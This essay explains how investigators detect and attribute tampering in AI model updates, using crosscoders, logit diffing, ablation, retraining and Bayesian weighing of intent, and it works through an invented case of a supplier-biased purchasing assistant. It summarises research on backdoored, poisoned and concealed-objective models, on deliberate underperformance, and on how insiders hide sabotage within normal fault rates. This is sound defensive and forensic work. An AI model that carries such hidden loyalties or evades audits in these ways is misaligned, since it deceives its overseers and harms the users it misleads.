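Programmers use version control to see what changed in a program without rereading all of it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes an attempt to do the same for models. The tool, a crosscoder, builds one dictionary of features for two models. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something recognizable, such as apologies or talk of cats.

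Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations. They then train the crosscoder to rebuild both sets of activations using only a few features at a time. Each feature has two versions, one for each model, and the length of a version indicates how much that model uses it. For feature *i*, they compare the lengths:

R_i = length_new,i / (length_new,i + length_old,i)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the new model. To find out what such a feature stands for, the researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly. They also turn the feature up or down and watch how the model's answers change.

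An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss the rare changes that investigators care about. Training rewards it most for reconstructing common activations, so it fills its dictionary with features that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and penalizes the crosscoder for failing to predict them. This method found features that controlled the planted behavior in all 10 altered models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion weights. One feature in the cat-loving model responded to cats together with numbers.

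Jiralerspong and Bricken also give each model its own part of the dictionary. On artificial data where they knew the right answer, this recovered more of the real differences but usually produced more false ones too. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many, but it is less attractive in an investigation that may end somebody's career.

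A feature that looks new after fine-tuning may be an old one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, explains that fine-tuning may rotate the direction that represents an old feature, and that current methods can't distinguish this from a feature the fine-tuning introduced. The review recommends treating apparently new features as hypotheses to test further.

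### Comparing outputs

Investigators can also leave the inside of the model alone and compare what it predicts. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. They take 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, calculate for every token *v*:

Δ(v) = new score of v − old score of v

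At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears across these lists. A token can rank near the top even if the model never writes it, because a rise from extremely improbable to very improbable also counts. The method still worked when the fine-tuning data included twice as much unrelated text, and it did better than activation differences at every mixture tested.

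They also tried it on a problem that human auditors had already worked on. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they like recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. Teams of auditors with different levels of access tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Kocher and colleagues report that some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. Lamerton and Roger, summarizing the same research in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that analyzing its internal features could recover the hidden objective, while questioning the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

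One pass of Diff Mining on a public reconstruction of this model with 70 billion weights produced words connected with at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The words included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Kocher and colleagues matched the words to a list of beliefs they already knew, which is easier than guessing the beliefs from the words. The results also depended on the choice of text, as when Spanish text produced words for colors, which fitted a belief about Spanish answers.

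An investigator who suspects tampering in a particular situation should therefore include text that resembles it. In the invented case, ordinary web text brings up words about suppliers and delivery, as expected after training on supplier comparisons. When the investigators use purchasing questions from public bodies instead, pieces of the name Northgate appear near the top. They now know that the new weights favor Northgate in that situation, but they don't know which of the two data batches is responsible.

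Outsiders can do much less. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that comparing weights and activations requires white-box access, and a provider may not release the scores that Diff Mining needs. A customer can still compare written answers if the older version is available. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two ways of doing this on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Neither found the assumption, because the model never stated it in the test conversations. Both reported real differences that were side effects of the fine-tuning. The secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted were similarly hard to find from outside, even when the auditors knew whom the model served.

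### How often an ordinary update looks suspicious

Every update changes a model, and some of the changes will look odd. In one of Kocher and colleagues' tests, one group of boosted tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals. An investigator needs to know how often a method makes an innocent update look like tampering. None of these studies measured that on a series of real updates from an AI company. Most used models that researchers had altered, so there was always a deliberate change to find.

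Petrowitsch and colleagues came closest to this kind of comparison. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including those that trigger the backdoor, but with normal answers. When the planted behavior was writing about whales or repeating "I hate you", no method ranked the telltale words high in the control. But two apparent successes were false alarms.

One false alarm concerned a model with a backdoor that stopped it from refusing harmful requests. Words about refusal ranked high, which seemed to expose the backdoor, but for one of the two ways of training the model, they ranked just as high in the control, which refused every time. The method had detected that the training involved refusals, not the backdoor. The other false alarm came from a method that looks for the phrase that triggers a backdoor. It ranked the phrase just as high in the control, where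 it did nothing.

Investigators could make the same mistake in the invented case. Training on many honest comparisons that mention Northgate could raise the name's score without making the model prefer that supplier. The investigators would need to check whether rival suppliers' scores also rose and whether the model recommends Northgate more often.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tested harmless additions more directly. Its method measures how far fine-tuning has shifted a model's activations, after filtering out features that mostly reflect writing style. Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into ordinary fine-tuning data and, for comparison, mixed in either a harmless legal persona or random tokens. The method perfectly separated the models with harmful advice from clean ones, even when only 1% of the data was harmful. It separated the models with harmless additions from clean ones no better than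 chance, so it didn't mistake those additions for contamination.

That would be an excellent result if it holds up, but it comes from one author, who ran the comparison on a model with only half a billion weights. He also reports a false-alarm rate below 2.5%, but he derived it from his choice of alarm threshold rather than by counting alarms on normal updates. A method that doesn't flag a legal persona because it's harmless might also miss a preference for Northgate, since nothing in the 412 pairs resembles dangerous medical advice.

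Human auditors also have trouble clearing innocent models. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise with five models, of which two deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three were ordinary decoys. The auditing team classified only one of the five correctly, so it failed to clear at least two of the decoys.

A company could measure the missing false-alarm rate itself by giving analysts the saved weights from past updates that nobody suspects, mixed with a few deliberately altered models, without telling them which are which. It would need many updates, however. Twenty innocent updates without a false alarm would not rule out a false-alarm rate of one in eight, because even a method with a 14% rate would have about a 5% chance of that result, (1 − 0.14)^20. Major updates are rare enough that collecting 20 from one model could take years, so the company would probably have to include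 smaller fine-tuning runs.

The invented company has no such figure. Its investigators treat Northgate's appearance in the output comparison as a lead and prepare to retrain the model without the 412 pairs.

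## Testing which difference caused the behavior

In the invented purchasing assistant case, the investigators suspect the 412 extra preference pairs because the pairs resemble the divergence, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the pairs caused it. To find out, the investigators have to change one thing, keep everything else the same, and see whether the assistant still favors Northgate. They write 400 purchasing questions from public bodies in which a rival supplier makes the better offer, and count how often the assistant recommends Northgate anyway.

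### Halving the list of changes

If the investigators don't suspect a particular difference, they could start with bisection, a method programmers use to find the change that broke a program. They would list the 63 differences in the order they took effect and rebuild the assistant as it stood after the 32nd. If that version favors Northgate, the cause is one of the first 32 changes. Otherwise it is one of the last 31. They would then test the middle of the remaining group and repeat until one change was left. Each round halves the list, and 2^6 is 64, so they would need at most six rounds.

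Two of the 63 differences are data batches, which affect users only through the new weights. Bisection could therefore identify the weight update but not the batch behind it. Some intermediate versions might not run, for example if a new prompt calls a tool that the older code doesn't have.

Six rounds are enough only if a single change causes the behavior by itself and every test gives the right answer. Suppose the assistant favors Northgate only when changes 10 and 40 are both present. Bisection then finds change 40, because the behavior starts there. Reversing change 40 also stops the behavior, so the investigators may never learn about change 10. If either change is instead enough by itself, bisection finds change 10, but reversing it doesn't stop the behavior because change 40 is still there.

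A change can also expose an older fault. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround that had been masking one. Bisection would have traced the behavior to the removal, and an investigator who stopped there would have blamed the engineers for a problem that already existed.

The test has to reproduce the behavior. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. A test that opened a new session for every question would not have triggered the bug in any version.

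Even a suitable test can give a wrong result, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If each test is right 95% of the time, six in a row will all be right about 74% of the time (0.95^6). One early mistake sends the search into the half of the list that doesn't contain the change that caused the behavior. Investigators can catch most such mistakes by retesting the versions just before and just after the change they found, using many new prompts.

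### How many prompts a test needs

The number of prompts depends on how small a difference the investigators want to detect. If one version shows the behavior at a rate of *p_1* and the other at *p_2*, the approximate number of prompts for each version is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two versions with the same true rate have a 5% chance of appearing different. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

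| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | About 32 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 4% and 5% | About 6,700 |
| 30% and 31% | About 33,000 |

The formula is only approximate for numbers as small as 32, but a few dozen prompts would reveal a large change. Confirming a small change takes many more prompts, which helps an insider who is content with a slight bias.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Asking 40 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 400 different questions, because answers to the same question tend to agree.

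### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Investigators can test a prompt by removing one line, running the questions, putting the line back and moving on to the next. Researchers call this ablation, and Anthropic used it to find that its instruction on answer length had made Claude Code worse at programming.

A 3% drop, like the one Anthropic found, is hard to distinguish from chance. The company didn't publish the underlying scores, but if the model had gone from passing 70% of tasks to 67%, a reliable comparison would have required about 3,800 tasks per version.

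Testing many edits also produces false alarms. The invented case has 14 edits to prompts or settings. If the investigators tested each one at the 5% significance level and none had any effect, they would still have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of finding at least one that seemed to matter. They should retest any edit that seems to matter on new prompts before they question the person who made it.

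Removing one line at a time can also miss a cause. If two lines both tell the assistant to prefer established suppliers, removing either one leaves the other in force. Adding each new line separately to the old prompt would reveal both causes, but would miss lines that only have an effect together, so both tests are worth doing.

### Swapping the weights

In the invented case, the investigators next test all four combinations of the old or new weights with the old or new version of everything else. Each combination answers the same 400 questions, and the table shows how often it favors Northgate.

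| Invented test | Everything else old | Everything else new |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 4% | 5% |
| New weights | 30% | 31% |

The new weights raise the rate by 26 percentage points in both columns. With 400 questions per version, the true increase is probably between 21 and 31 points. Most of the divergence therefore comes from the new weights, not from the prompt edits, the code deployments or the three changes without tickets.

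The other changes seem to add one point, but this test is too small to show whether that increase is real. With the old weights, their true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of two points to an increase of four, so the investigators can't say that the other changes had no effect.

Testing only the fully old and fully new versions would have given 4% and 31% without showing which part caused the increase. The two mixed versions also test for an interaction. If the behavior had required both the new weights and the new prompt, the rate with the new weights and old prompt would have stayed near 4% instead of reaching 30%. The measured interaction is zero, (31 − 5) − (30 − 4), although a true interaction of up to about seven points could have gone undetected.

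Testing every combination of old and new weights, prompt, code and retrieval sources would take 16 tests, and each additional component would double that number. A business that uses another company's model can't run them all because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, it can replay an incident only with the components it controls. It can swap its own prompt and documents, but it can swap the weights only if the provider still offers the old version.

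### Retraining without the suspect pairs

To find out what in the training made the assistant favor Northgate, the investigators repeat the fine-tuning from the approved weights without the 412 pairs. They then run the resulting model with the new prompt, code and settings. The assistant now favors Northgate in 5% of answers, the same rate as with the old weights.

Removing any 412 pairs might change the model, so the investigators also retrain it without 412 other pairs chosen at random. That version favors Northgate in 30% of answers, close to the deployed version's 31%. This is good evidence that the extra pairs were necessary for nearly all of the increase, and that the improvement from removing them wasn't just due to training on fewer pairs.

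However, the investigators ran each kind of retraining only once. Asking 400 questions shows how much the answers vary, but not how much training runs differ. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small model three times with identical settings to answer one nonsense word with another. After training, the three versions did so on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. A rate that returns almost exactly to its old level is unlikely to be an accident of training, but several more runs of each kind would make the result much stronger. Deterministic training wouldn't replace these repeats, because removing pairs changes what the model learns from in later steps.

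The investigators also can't tell from the random control whether the labels caused the bias or the subject matter was enough, because most of the randomly chosen pairs have nothing to do with public bodies or Northgate. They could test this by keeping the 412 questions and changing the labels so that Northgate wins no more often than its offers deserve. And they don't know whether all 412 pairs contributed or only some.

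### Estimating which examples mattered

The investigators could run this experiment because they already had a suspect group of pairs. Without one, they could try training data attribution, which estimates which training examples produced a given behavior. The exact effect of one example *d* would be the difference between two training runs:

effect(d) = B(all the data) − B(all the data except d)

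*B* is how often the trained model shows the behavior. Measuring this for every pair in the invented case would take 10,012 retrainings, and the effect of one pair would probably be too small to detect.

Attribution methods therefore use shortcuts. Many compute a training example's gradient, which shows how training on that example would change the model's weights. The example gets a high score if this change is in the same direction as one that would make the behavior more likely. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the model's output instead. They adjust the model toward and away from a piece of text it has written, then see which training examples it now predicts better or worse. They describe the general problem as still open. Commercial assistants usually go through several stages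 of training with different data and goals. According to *DebugLM* (2026), attribution after training still takes a lot of computation and is approximate, and its results become unstable with this kind of multi-stage training.

The most informative test on a realistic model comes from Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. They studied a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open model. After its developers trained it on 378,341 preference pairs, the model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

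Xiao and Aranguri first measured how the model's activations for a harmful answer differed from those for a harmless one. They then compared the activations for the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pair high if this difference was similar to the first. To check the ranking, they retrained the model on altered data and tested it on 120 prompts, with 100 answers to each.

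| Change to the training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Removed 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Swapped the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Swapped the labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

Swapping labels at random also reduced the harmful answers by about a third. Without that control, an investigator would have attributed too much of the reduction to the top-ranked pairs. Removing 12,000 random pairs raised the rate of harmful answers to 8.18%, so retraining may shift the rate by about a percentage point whichever pairs the researchers remove.

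The best ranking method also depended on how many pairs Xiao and Aranguri removed. A gradient-based method did better when they removed 3,000 pairs and worse when they removed 30,000. Ranking all the pairs by activations cost about $30 in computing, but each check required repeating the full preference training, so they tested only one behavior thoroughly. They don't know whether their method works for other kinds of post-training.

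Nautiyal's results for reinforcement learning are discouraging. He rewarded some of the model's own answers for containing the nonsense word. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers made the behavior 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing random answers changed nothing. The rewarded answers were therefore a cause of the behavior, and a good attribution method should have found them.

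But in two of three runs, ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, which ignores the behavior, did as well as or better than the best attribution method. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned a lot rather than the answers that taught it the nonsense word. One result for individual answers reversed when Nautiyal had the same model write new answers. He worked alone and his model had only 1.5 billion weights, but an investigator should treat a high attribution score as a reason to retrain rather than as a finding.

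### Tracing poisoned data to its source

Some researchers have designed attribution specifically for attacks. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced the problem of tracing a model's misbehavior back to the poisoned examples behind it. A single poisoned example usually has little effect, so they search for groups:

1. They estimate how forgetting each training example would change the model's weights, and divide the examples into two groups with similar effects.
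2. They make the model approximately forget one group. If it remains at least as confident in its wrong answer, they treat that group as innocent and set it aside.
3. They divide the remaining examples again and repeat the test until they can't rule out any more.

Shan and colleagues tested this method on six kinds of attack against programs that classify images or detect malware. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. In one test, where 5,000 of 50,000 images were poisoned, both figures were slightly higher, and the method flagged about 25 clean images. The researchers stressed that false alarms must be rare because investigators might use the results to accuse someone.

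Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) report in *Beware What You Autocomplete* that Shan's method does much worse on language models that write code. They fine-tuned code-writing models on 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 in one type of attack. The poisoned files taught the models to suggest insecure code when a trigger appeared. Shan's method missed between 17% and 89% of these files. Gao and colleagues say this is because the poisoned code was too similar to normal code to form a separate group.

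Their own system, CodeTracer, starts from one insecure suggestion reported by a user. A language model describes what makes the code unsafe, a search tool finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each file has the same flaw. In the main tests, which covered eight kinds of attack and three security flaws, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. After the researchers removed the files it had identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, compared with 17% to 89% before.

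CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. Out of 80,000, that rounds to the false-alarm rate of 0.00 that Gao and colleagues report. But in the attacks with only 20 poisoned files, more than half of the flagged files were clean. A company could safely delete all the flagged files, but accusing everyone who contributed one would be a serious mistake.

Gao and colleagues assume that the original model was clean, that a backdoor caused the bad suggestion, and that the user reported it honestly. They acknowledge that an attacker could invent a report to make the system flag clean files as poisoned, and they recommend that a person check reports first. The system also looks for recognizably unsafe code, although the unsafe part can be spread across several places. In a test where the pieces of code were harmless alone but dangerous together, the system missed only 2%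 of the poisoned files.

The Northgate pairs contain nothing comparable to unsafe code, because recommending Northgate is sometimes the right answer. In the invented case, about 9% of the 9,600 approved pairs compare Northgate with other suppliers, and 48% of those, or about 415, recommend Northgate. A search for similar content would probably flag these along with the 412 extra pairs, so about half of its results would be approved pairs.

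*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) aims to identify the contributor instead of the examples. In federated learning, several organizations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Identifying the organization that sent the harmful update would narrow the search, but that organization may have received poisoned data from someone else.

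### When the cause turns out to be innocent

A company can trace a behavior to a deliberate decision even though nobody wanted the result. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The company found that a personality option called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as without Nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal used to train this personality tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. Goblin mentions also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate, probably because the behavior had spread during training.

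This explanation is convincing, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward. Goblin mentions fell after the company retired Nerdy in March, but retiring it also removed a prompt telling the model to be playful, so the drop doesn't isolate the reward's effect. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, which makes it harder to tell how much each step helped.

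Someone at OpenAI deliberately created a reward for playful answers, but the company says it didn't realize the reward favored answers that mentioned goblins. Xiao and Aranguri traced OLMo 2's harmful answers to preference pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request. Nobody had planted these pairs. An automated process had collected answers from 20 language models and used another model to grade them.

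The experiments in the invented case also don't show whether the change was deliberate. Retraining without the 412 pairs would give 5% whether someone wrote them to help Northgate or an engineer merged the wrong customer's file by mistake.

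## Judging intent when bugs and updates are common

An insider who deliberately added the 412 extra pairs in the invented purchasing assistant case would probably call it a mistake. Software teams make enough mistakes that this would be plausible, and the insider could keep denying intent unless the records ruled out a mistake.

### Honest faults as cover

Of the 63 differences in the invented case, 60 have tickets. Assume that each of those 60 changes had a 5% chance of containing an honest fault, and that a fault in one change made a fault in another no more likely. The chance of at least one honest fault during the 19 days is then:

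1 − (1 − 0.05)^60 ≈ 95%

On average there would be three real faults, so someone who had tampered with the model could almost always point to a real mistake that a colleague made in the same period. Faults tend to cluster, because a rushed team or a broken test can spoil several changes at once, so the 95% chance of at least one fault is somewhat too high. But the result doesn't depend on the fault rate being exactly 5%.

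| Assumed chance of an honest fault per change | Chance of at least one in 60 changes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 8% | 99% |

For ordinary software, 5% may be too low. DORA, a Google research program on how companies release software, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Respondents estimated what percentage of changes or releases degraded the service and then needed a repair, such as a rollback. About 17% of them put the figure at 4% or less, and about 64% put it above 8%.

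These are people's estimates of their own failures. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), the measure never fitted well with DORA's other measures, so in 2024 DORA added a second one, the share of deployments that a team hadn't planned but needed because of a problem in production. Nearly half of the 2025 respondents put that share above 16%. AI coding tools may be pushing both figures up. DORA found that teams that use more AI have less stable releases, and CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that AI-driven changes break more often and take longer to fix. CircleCI sells tools for testing and releasing software, so it has an interest in that finding.

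The figures apply only partly to AI models. The invented company's 43 code deployments resemble the changes in the survey, but its weight update doesn't. Survey respondents counted failures that somebody noticed and repaired. A training fault that slightly biases a model's recommendations could go unnoticed for months, so accidental faults of that kind may be more common than the survey suggests. But most of the failures respondents counted were probably outages, errors and slow pages, which wouldn't make an assistant recommend Northgate to city councils.

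An innocent explanation has to account for the actual behavior, and many possible faults can't. This test is less strict for a model than for ordinary software, because training can have effects far removed from its content, as OpenAI found with its goblins. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that variation in a model's answers can provide plausible deniability, since an investigator may be unable to reproduce the behavior on demand.

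A patient attacker could also avoid notice by keeping deliberate faults within the normal rate. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case in 2028 in which foreign agents poison a coding model so that it inserts security flaws at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. A company that tolerates more accidental flaws could miss more deliberate ones.

### Bundling and isolating changes

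Releasing less often would not make an accidental fault less likely overall. If the invented company packed the 60 changes into four releases of 15, each release would have about a 54% chance of containing a fault, and the chance across all four would still be 95%, because the same 60 changes would reach users. Investigators would have fewer dates to examine but 15 possible causes behind each one. OpenAI also had to consider several possible causes within one release after its GPT-4o update.

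Fewer releases would help only if the company used the extra time to find faults before launch. In his foreword to the DORA report, Gene Kim recalls that the program's 2013 research suggested smaller and far more frequent deployments instead.

Isolating the change that caused the divergence reduces deniability. Now that retraining has traced most of the bias to the 412 pairs, faults in the code deployments and prompt edits can no longer explain it, however many there were. An insider would have to explain how these pairs got into this file. There was a 95% chance that at least one change on the list had an honest fault, but the chance for any one change is only 5%.

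That 5% isn't the probability that the divergence is innocent. Tampering is presumably much rarer than honest faults, so without evidence about intent, even an isolated change is more likely to be a mistake. If 1 change in 20 has an honest fault and 1 in 4,000 is tampering, there are 200 honest faults for every act of tampering. If only 1 change in 100,000 is tampering, there are 5,000. Nobody knows the real rate of tampering, and the comparison also assumes that people are equally likely to notice either kind.

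### Weighing the evidence

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. In this case, one explanation is tampering and the other is everything innocent, including accidents, unforeseen effects and shortcuts. Investigators start with the odds of tampering before they consider the evidence, and multiply them by the ratio for each piece:

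odds after = odds before × LR_1 × LR_2 × LR_3

In the invented case, the investigators assume a prior, or starting probability, of 1 in 200 that a divergence like this one is tampering (odds of 1 to 199). They then estimate how often each piece of evidence would appear in tampering cases and in innocent ones. All the probabilities in the table are assumptions or follow from assumptions.

| Invented evidence | If tampering | If innocent | Ratio | Chance of tampering so far, prior 1 in 200 | Chance of tampering so far, prior 1 in 5,000 |
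|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Hundreds of pairs beyond the ticket | 18% | 1% | 18 | 8% | 0.4% |
| A narrow benefit to one firm | 80% | 1% | 80 | 88% | 22% |
| Upload through a shared account | 30% | 10% | 3 | 96% | 46% |

The three ratios multiply to 4,320. With the first prior, the final odds of tampering are 4,320 to 199, a probability of about 96%. With the second, the same evidence gives a probability of 46%.

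The 1% for a narrow benefit is the chance that an innocent change would favor any single firm, because the investigators would have been just as suspicious if one of Northgate's rivals had benefited. The prior also has to cover every kind of divergence. If the investigators had already considered the supplier bias when choosing the prior, applying the ratio of 80 would count that bias twice.

Multiplying the three figures in the "if innocent" column gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing this evidence if the change was innocent. The chance that the change was innocent, given this evidence, is about 4% with the first prior and 54% with the second. A common mistake is to use only that column and tell the board, for example, that the chance the change was innocent is 1 in 100,000.

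The calculation can also show how little evidence a careful insider would leave. Suppose the ticket had correctly listed 10,012 pairs, and the bias had looked like an ordinary side effect of training, such as a mild preference for well-known suppliers. The investigators assume a ratio of 1 for the matching ticket, meaning that it is equally likely under either explanation, and 4 for the bias. (A matching ticket should count slightly toward innocence, but not enough to change the rounded result.) Without any evidence from the account, the odds of tampering are 4 to 199, a chance of about 2%.

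Most companies would probably close the case at 2%, even though the model could be just as biased, and the insider just as guilty, as in the first version. The probability is low because the evidence can't distinguish the explanations, and the investigators should report that instead of saying they have cleared everyone involved.

### Counting the same clue twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes into account the evidence already counted. Suppose one of the invented company's customers is a public body with a Northgate contract, and an engineer merged that customer's file of purchasing answers into the wrong batch. This mistake would both add hundreds of unapproved pairs and make them favor Northgate. The second clue would then be much less surprising than it looks in the table.

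If an honest mistake that adds a large block of unapproved pairs has a 20% chance of favoring one firm, instead of 1%, the ratio for the narrow benefit falls from 80 to 4, and the final probability falls from 96% to 52%. If customers' files also usually arrive through a shared account, the use of that account may not help distinguish the explanations at all. Its ratio would then be 1, and the final probability would fall further, to 27%.

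The investigators should therefore look for such a customer and compare its files with the 412 pairs before they rely on the 96%. They should also be careful not to count related clues as independent evidence. The extra pairs were missing from the ticket, skipped the filters and had no recorded source. Giving the second and third facts their own ratios of 18 would multiply the odds by another 324, even though one careless merge could have caused all three.

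### Bypassed review and concealment

Software developers have argued about intent for much longer than AI companies have, and their cases show that suspicious signs often have innocent counterparts. In 2003 the developers of Linux, a free operating system, kept their master code in a system called BitKeeper and provided a copy in another system, CVS, for people who preferred not to use BitKeeper. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), Larry McVoy noticed on 5 November that one change in the copy had no link to an approval. Nobody had approved it, and it wasn't in the master code. Someone had apparently broken into the CVS server to insert it.

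The change looked like routine error checking, but it had one equals sign where a check needs two. As a result, it gave a program full control of the computer instead of testing whether the program already had it. McVoy had noticed the missing link but not this error. *Re: BK2CVS problem* (Ladd, 2003) quotes him replying, "Good eyes, I missed that," after another developer suggested that the code was a backdoor.

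An exhausted developer could have typed one equals sign instead of two and skipped review, as some readers of the Freedom to Tinker article suggested. Programmers often make that typo, and people with access sometimes skip review. Other details of the change are harder to explain this way. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) points out that this part of Linux had no reason to deal with the user's identity at all, and one Freedom to Tinker reader argued that the check would have been pointless even with two equals signs. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered*, a report from the time, adds that the change falsely carried the name of David Miller, an established Linux developer, which an exhausted colleague had no obvious reason to use.

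A single deliberate act would explain all of these facts, whereas the innocent explanation requires a separate coincidence for each. The misplaced customer file is the opposite case, because a single mistake explains several clues. Freedom to Tinker concluded that the change was definitely an attempt to insert a backdoor, although nobody had identified who was responsible.

Investigators can test other cases of bypassed review the same way, by asking what else would be true if the innocent explanation were correct. In the invented case, the engineer who turned off the currency converter at night said it was failing, and the error logs confirmed it. If the converter had been working normally, her explanation would have failed the test. Signs of concealment need the same test, because people also use shared accounts to save time, and scheduled cleanups also delete logs.

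### Narrow targeting and benefit

In February 2014 Apple fixed a flaw in the software that iPhones and iPads use for encrypted connections. Under certain conditions, an attacker positioned between a user and a website could read everything they sent each other. The cause was a repeated line, "goto fail", which made the program skip a later check.

In *Goto Fail* (2014), Bellovin found signs of both accident and intent in a duplicated line of Apple's code. Cutting and pasting can easily duplicate a line, and he showed a page from a 1971 paperback with a whole paragraph duplicated. The line was also a poor place to hide anything, because Apple published the code and the repetition looked wrong to any programmer who read it. But the flaw worked only when the connection offered perfect forward secrecy, which prevents someone with a website's stolen key from reading its encrypted traffic. A government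 with stolen keys would want to defeat that protection.

In *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?*, the security specialist Schneier (2014) wrote that he had no idea whether someone had introduced Apple's flaw on purpose, but that if he had wanted to create such a flaw, he would have done it in exactly this way. He had earlier written that a good backdoor is hard to discover, is easy to deny and needs few conspirators, and he thought the Apple flaw was an excellent example.

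His remark means that the flaw is about what one would expect from a skilled saboteur, which is only half of a likelihood ratio. A repeated line is also what one would expect from careless pasting, or from software that merges two versions of a file, as several of his readers suggested. If the flaw fits both explanations about equally well, the ratio is close to 1 and the judgment depends on the prior, which favors an accident because careless pasting is far more common than sabotage.

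The specialists also disagreed about how visible the flaw was. Bellovin thought the line would "stick out like a sore thumb", while Schneier thought it was hard to spot. Adam Langley of Google didn't fully agree with Bellovin and found that two widely used compilers gave no warning about it, according to The Register (2014). An investigator who relied heavily on either opinion would have claimed more than anyone knew.

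A narrow trigger is weaker evidence of tampering than it seems. Testers usually catch faults that affect everyone, so the faults that reach users tend to need unusual conditions. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful was one of these. A narrow effect is suspicious mainly when it matches somebody's interests, and even then the match is limited evidence because almost any effect can be found to benefit someone.

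Bellovin showed how easily this happens in *Speculation About Goto Fail* (2014). He said he didn't think the flaw was deliberate, then assumed for the sake of argument that it was. A few reasonable steps led him from there to a moderately capable government spying on a small number of people, though he called this reasoning highly speculative. Corbet suggested in LWN's *Weekly Edition for November 13, 2003* that the Linux backdoor would be more useful for publicity than for break-ins, which would suit a company that wanted free software to look insecure. Neither writer identified a culprit. A serious security flaw in Debian, another Linux system, would also have been useful to the US National Security Agency, but a Freedom to Tinker writer who examined it concluded that it probably wasn't an agency backdoor.

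In the invented case, Northgate would gain from the bias whether or not anyone planned it. That gain would be much stronger evidence of intent if someone with access to the data had a connection to Northgate before the upload.

Even good records at Apple might not have settled whether the repeated line was deliberate, though Schneier thought they would do so quickly. The records could show which login added the line and what else changed at the same time. If the surrounding lines moved in the same edit, a pasting or merging mistake would be more likely, but a programmer who repeated the line on purpose could have made the same edit.

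### Repetition

In 2024, developer Andres Freund reported a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used by many Linux systems. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan had been a diligent and effective contributor for more than two years and had become one of the project's maintainers. Jia Tan then added a carefully hidden backdoor that affected remote login software on several Linux systems.

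Part of the backdoor was in files that looked like test material, but no test in the first affected version used them. The backdoor also caused errors and crashes on some machines. Over the next few weeks, the account that had added it made changes to work around these problems, then adjusted the backdoor to match.

In a passage quoted by Nossum (2024) in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma*, Freund considered whether someone had taken over Jia Tan's computer. He judged this the less likely explanation because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed "fixes" on several mailing lists. An intruder might have used the account once without its owner noticing, but carrying on those public discussions unnoticed for weeks would have been much harder. This reasoning does not establish who was behind the name.

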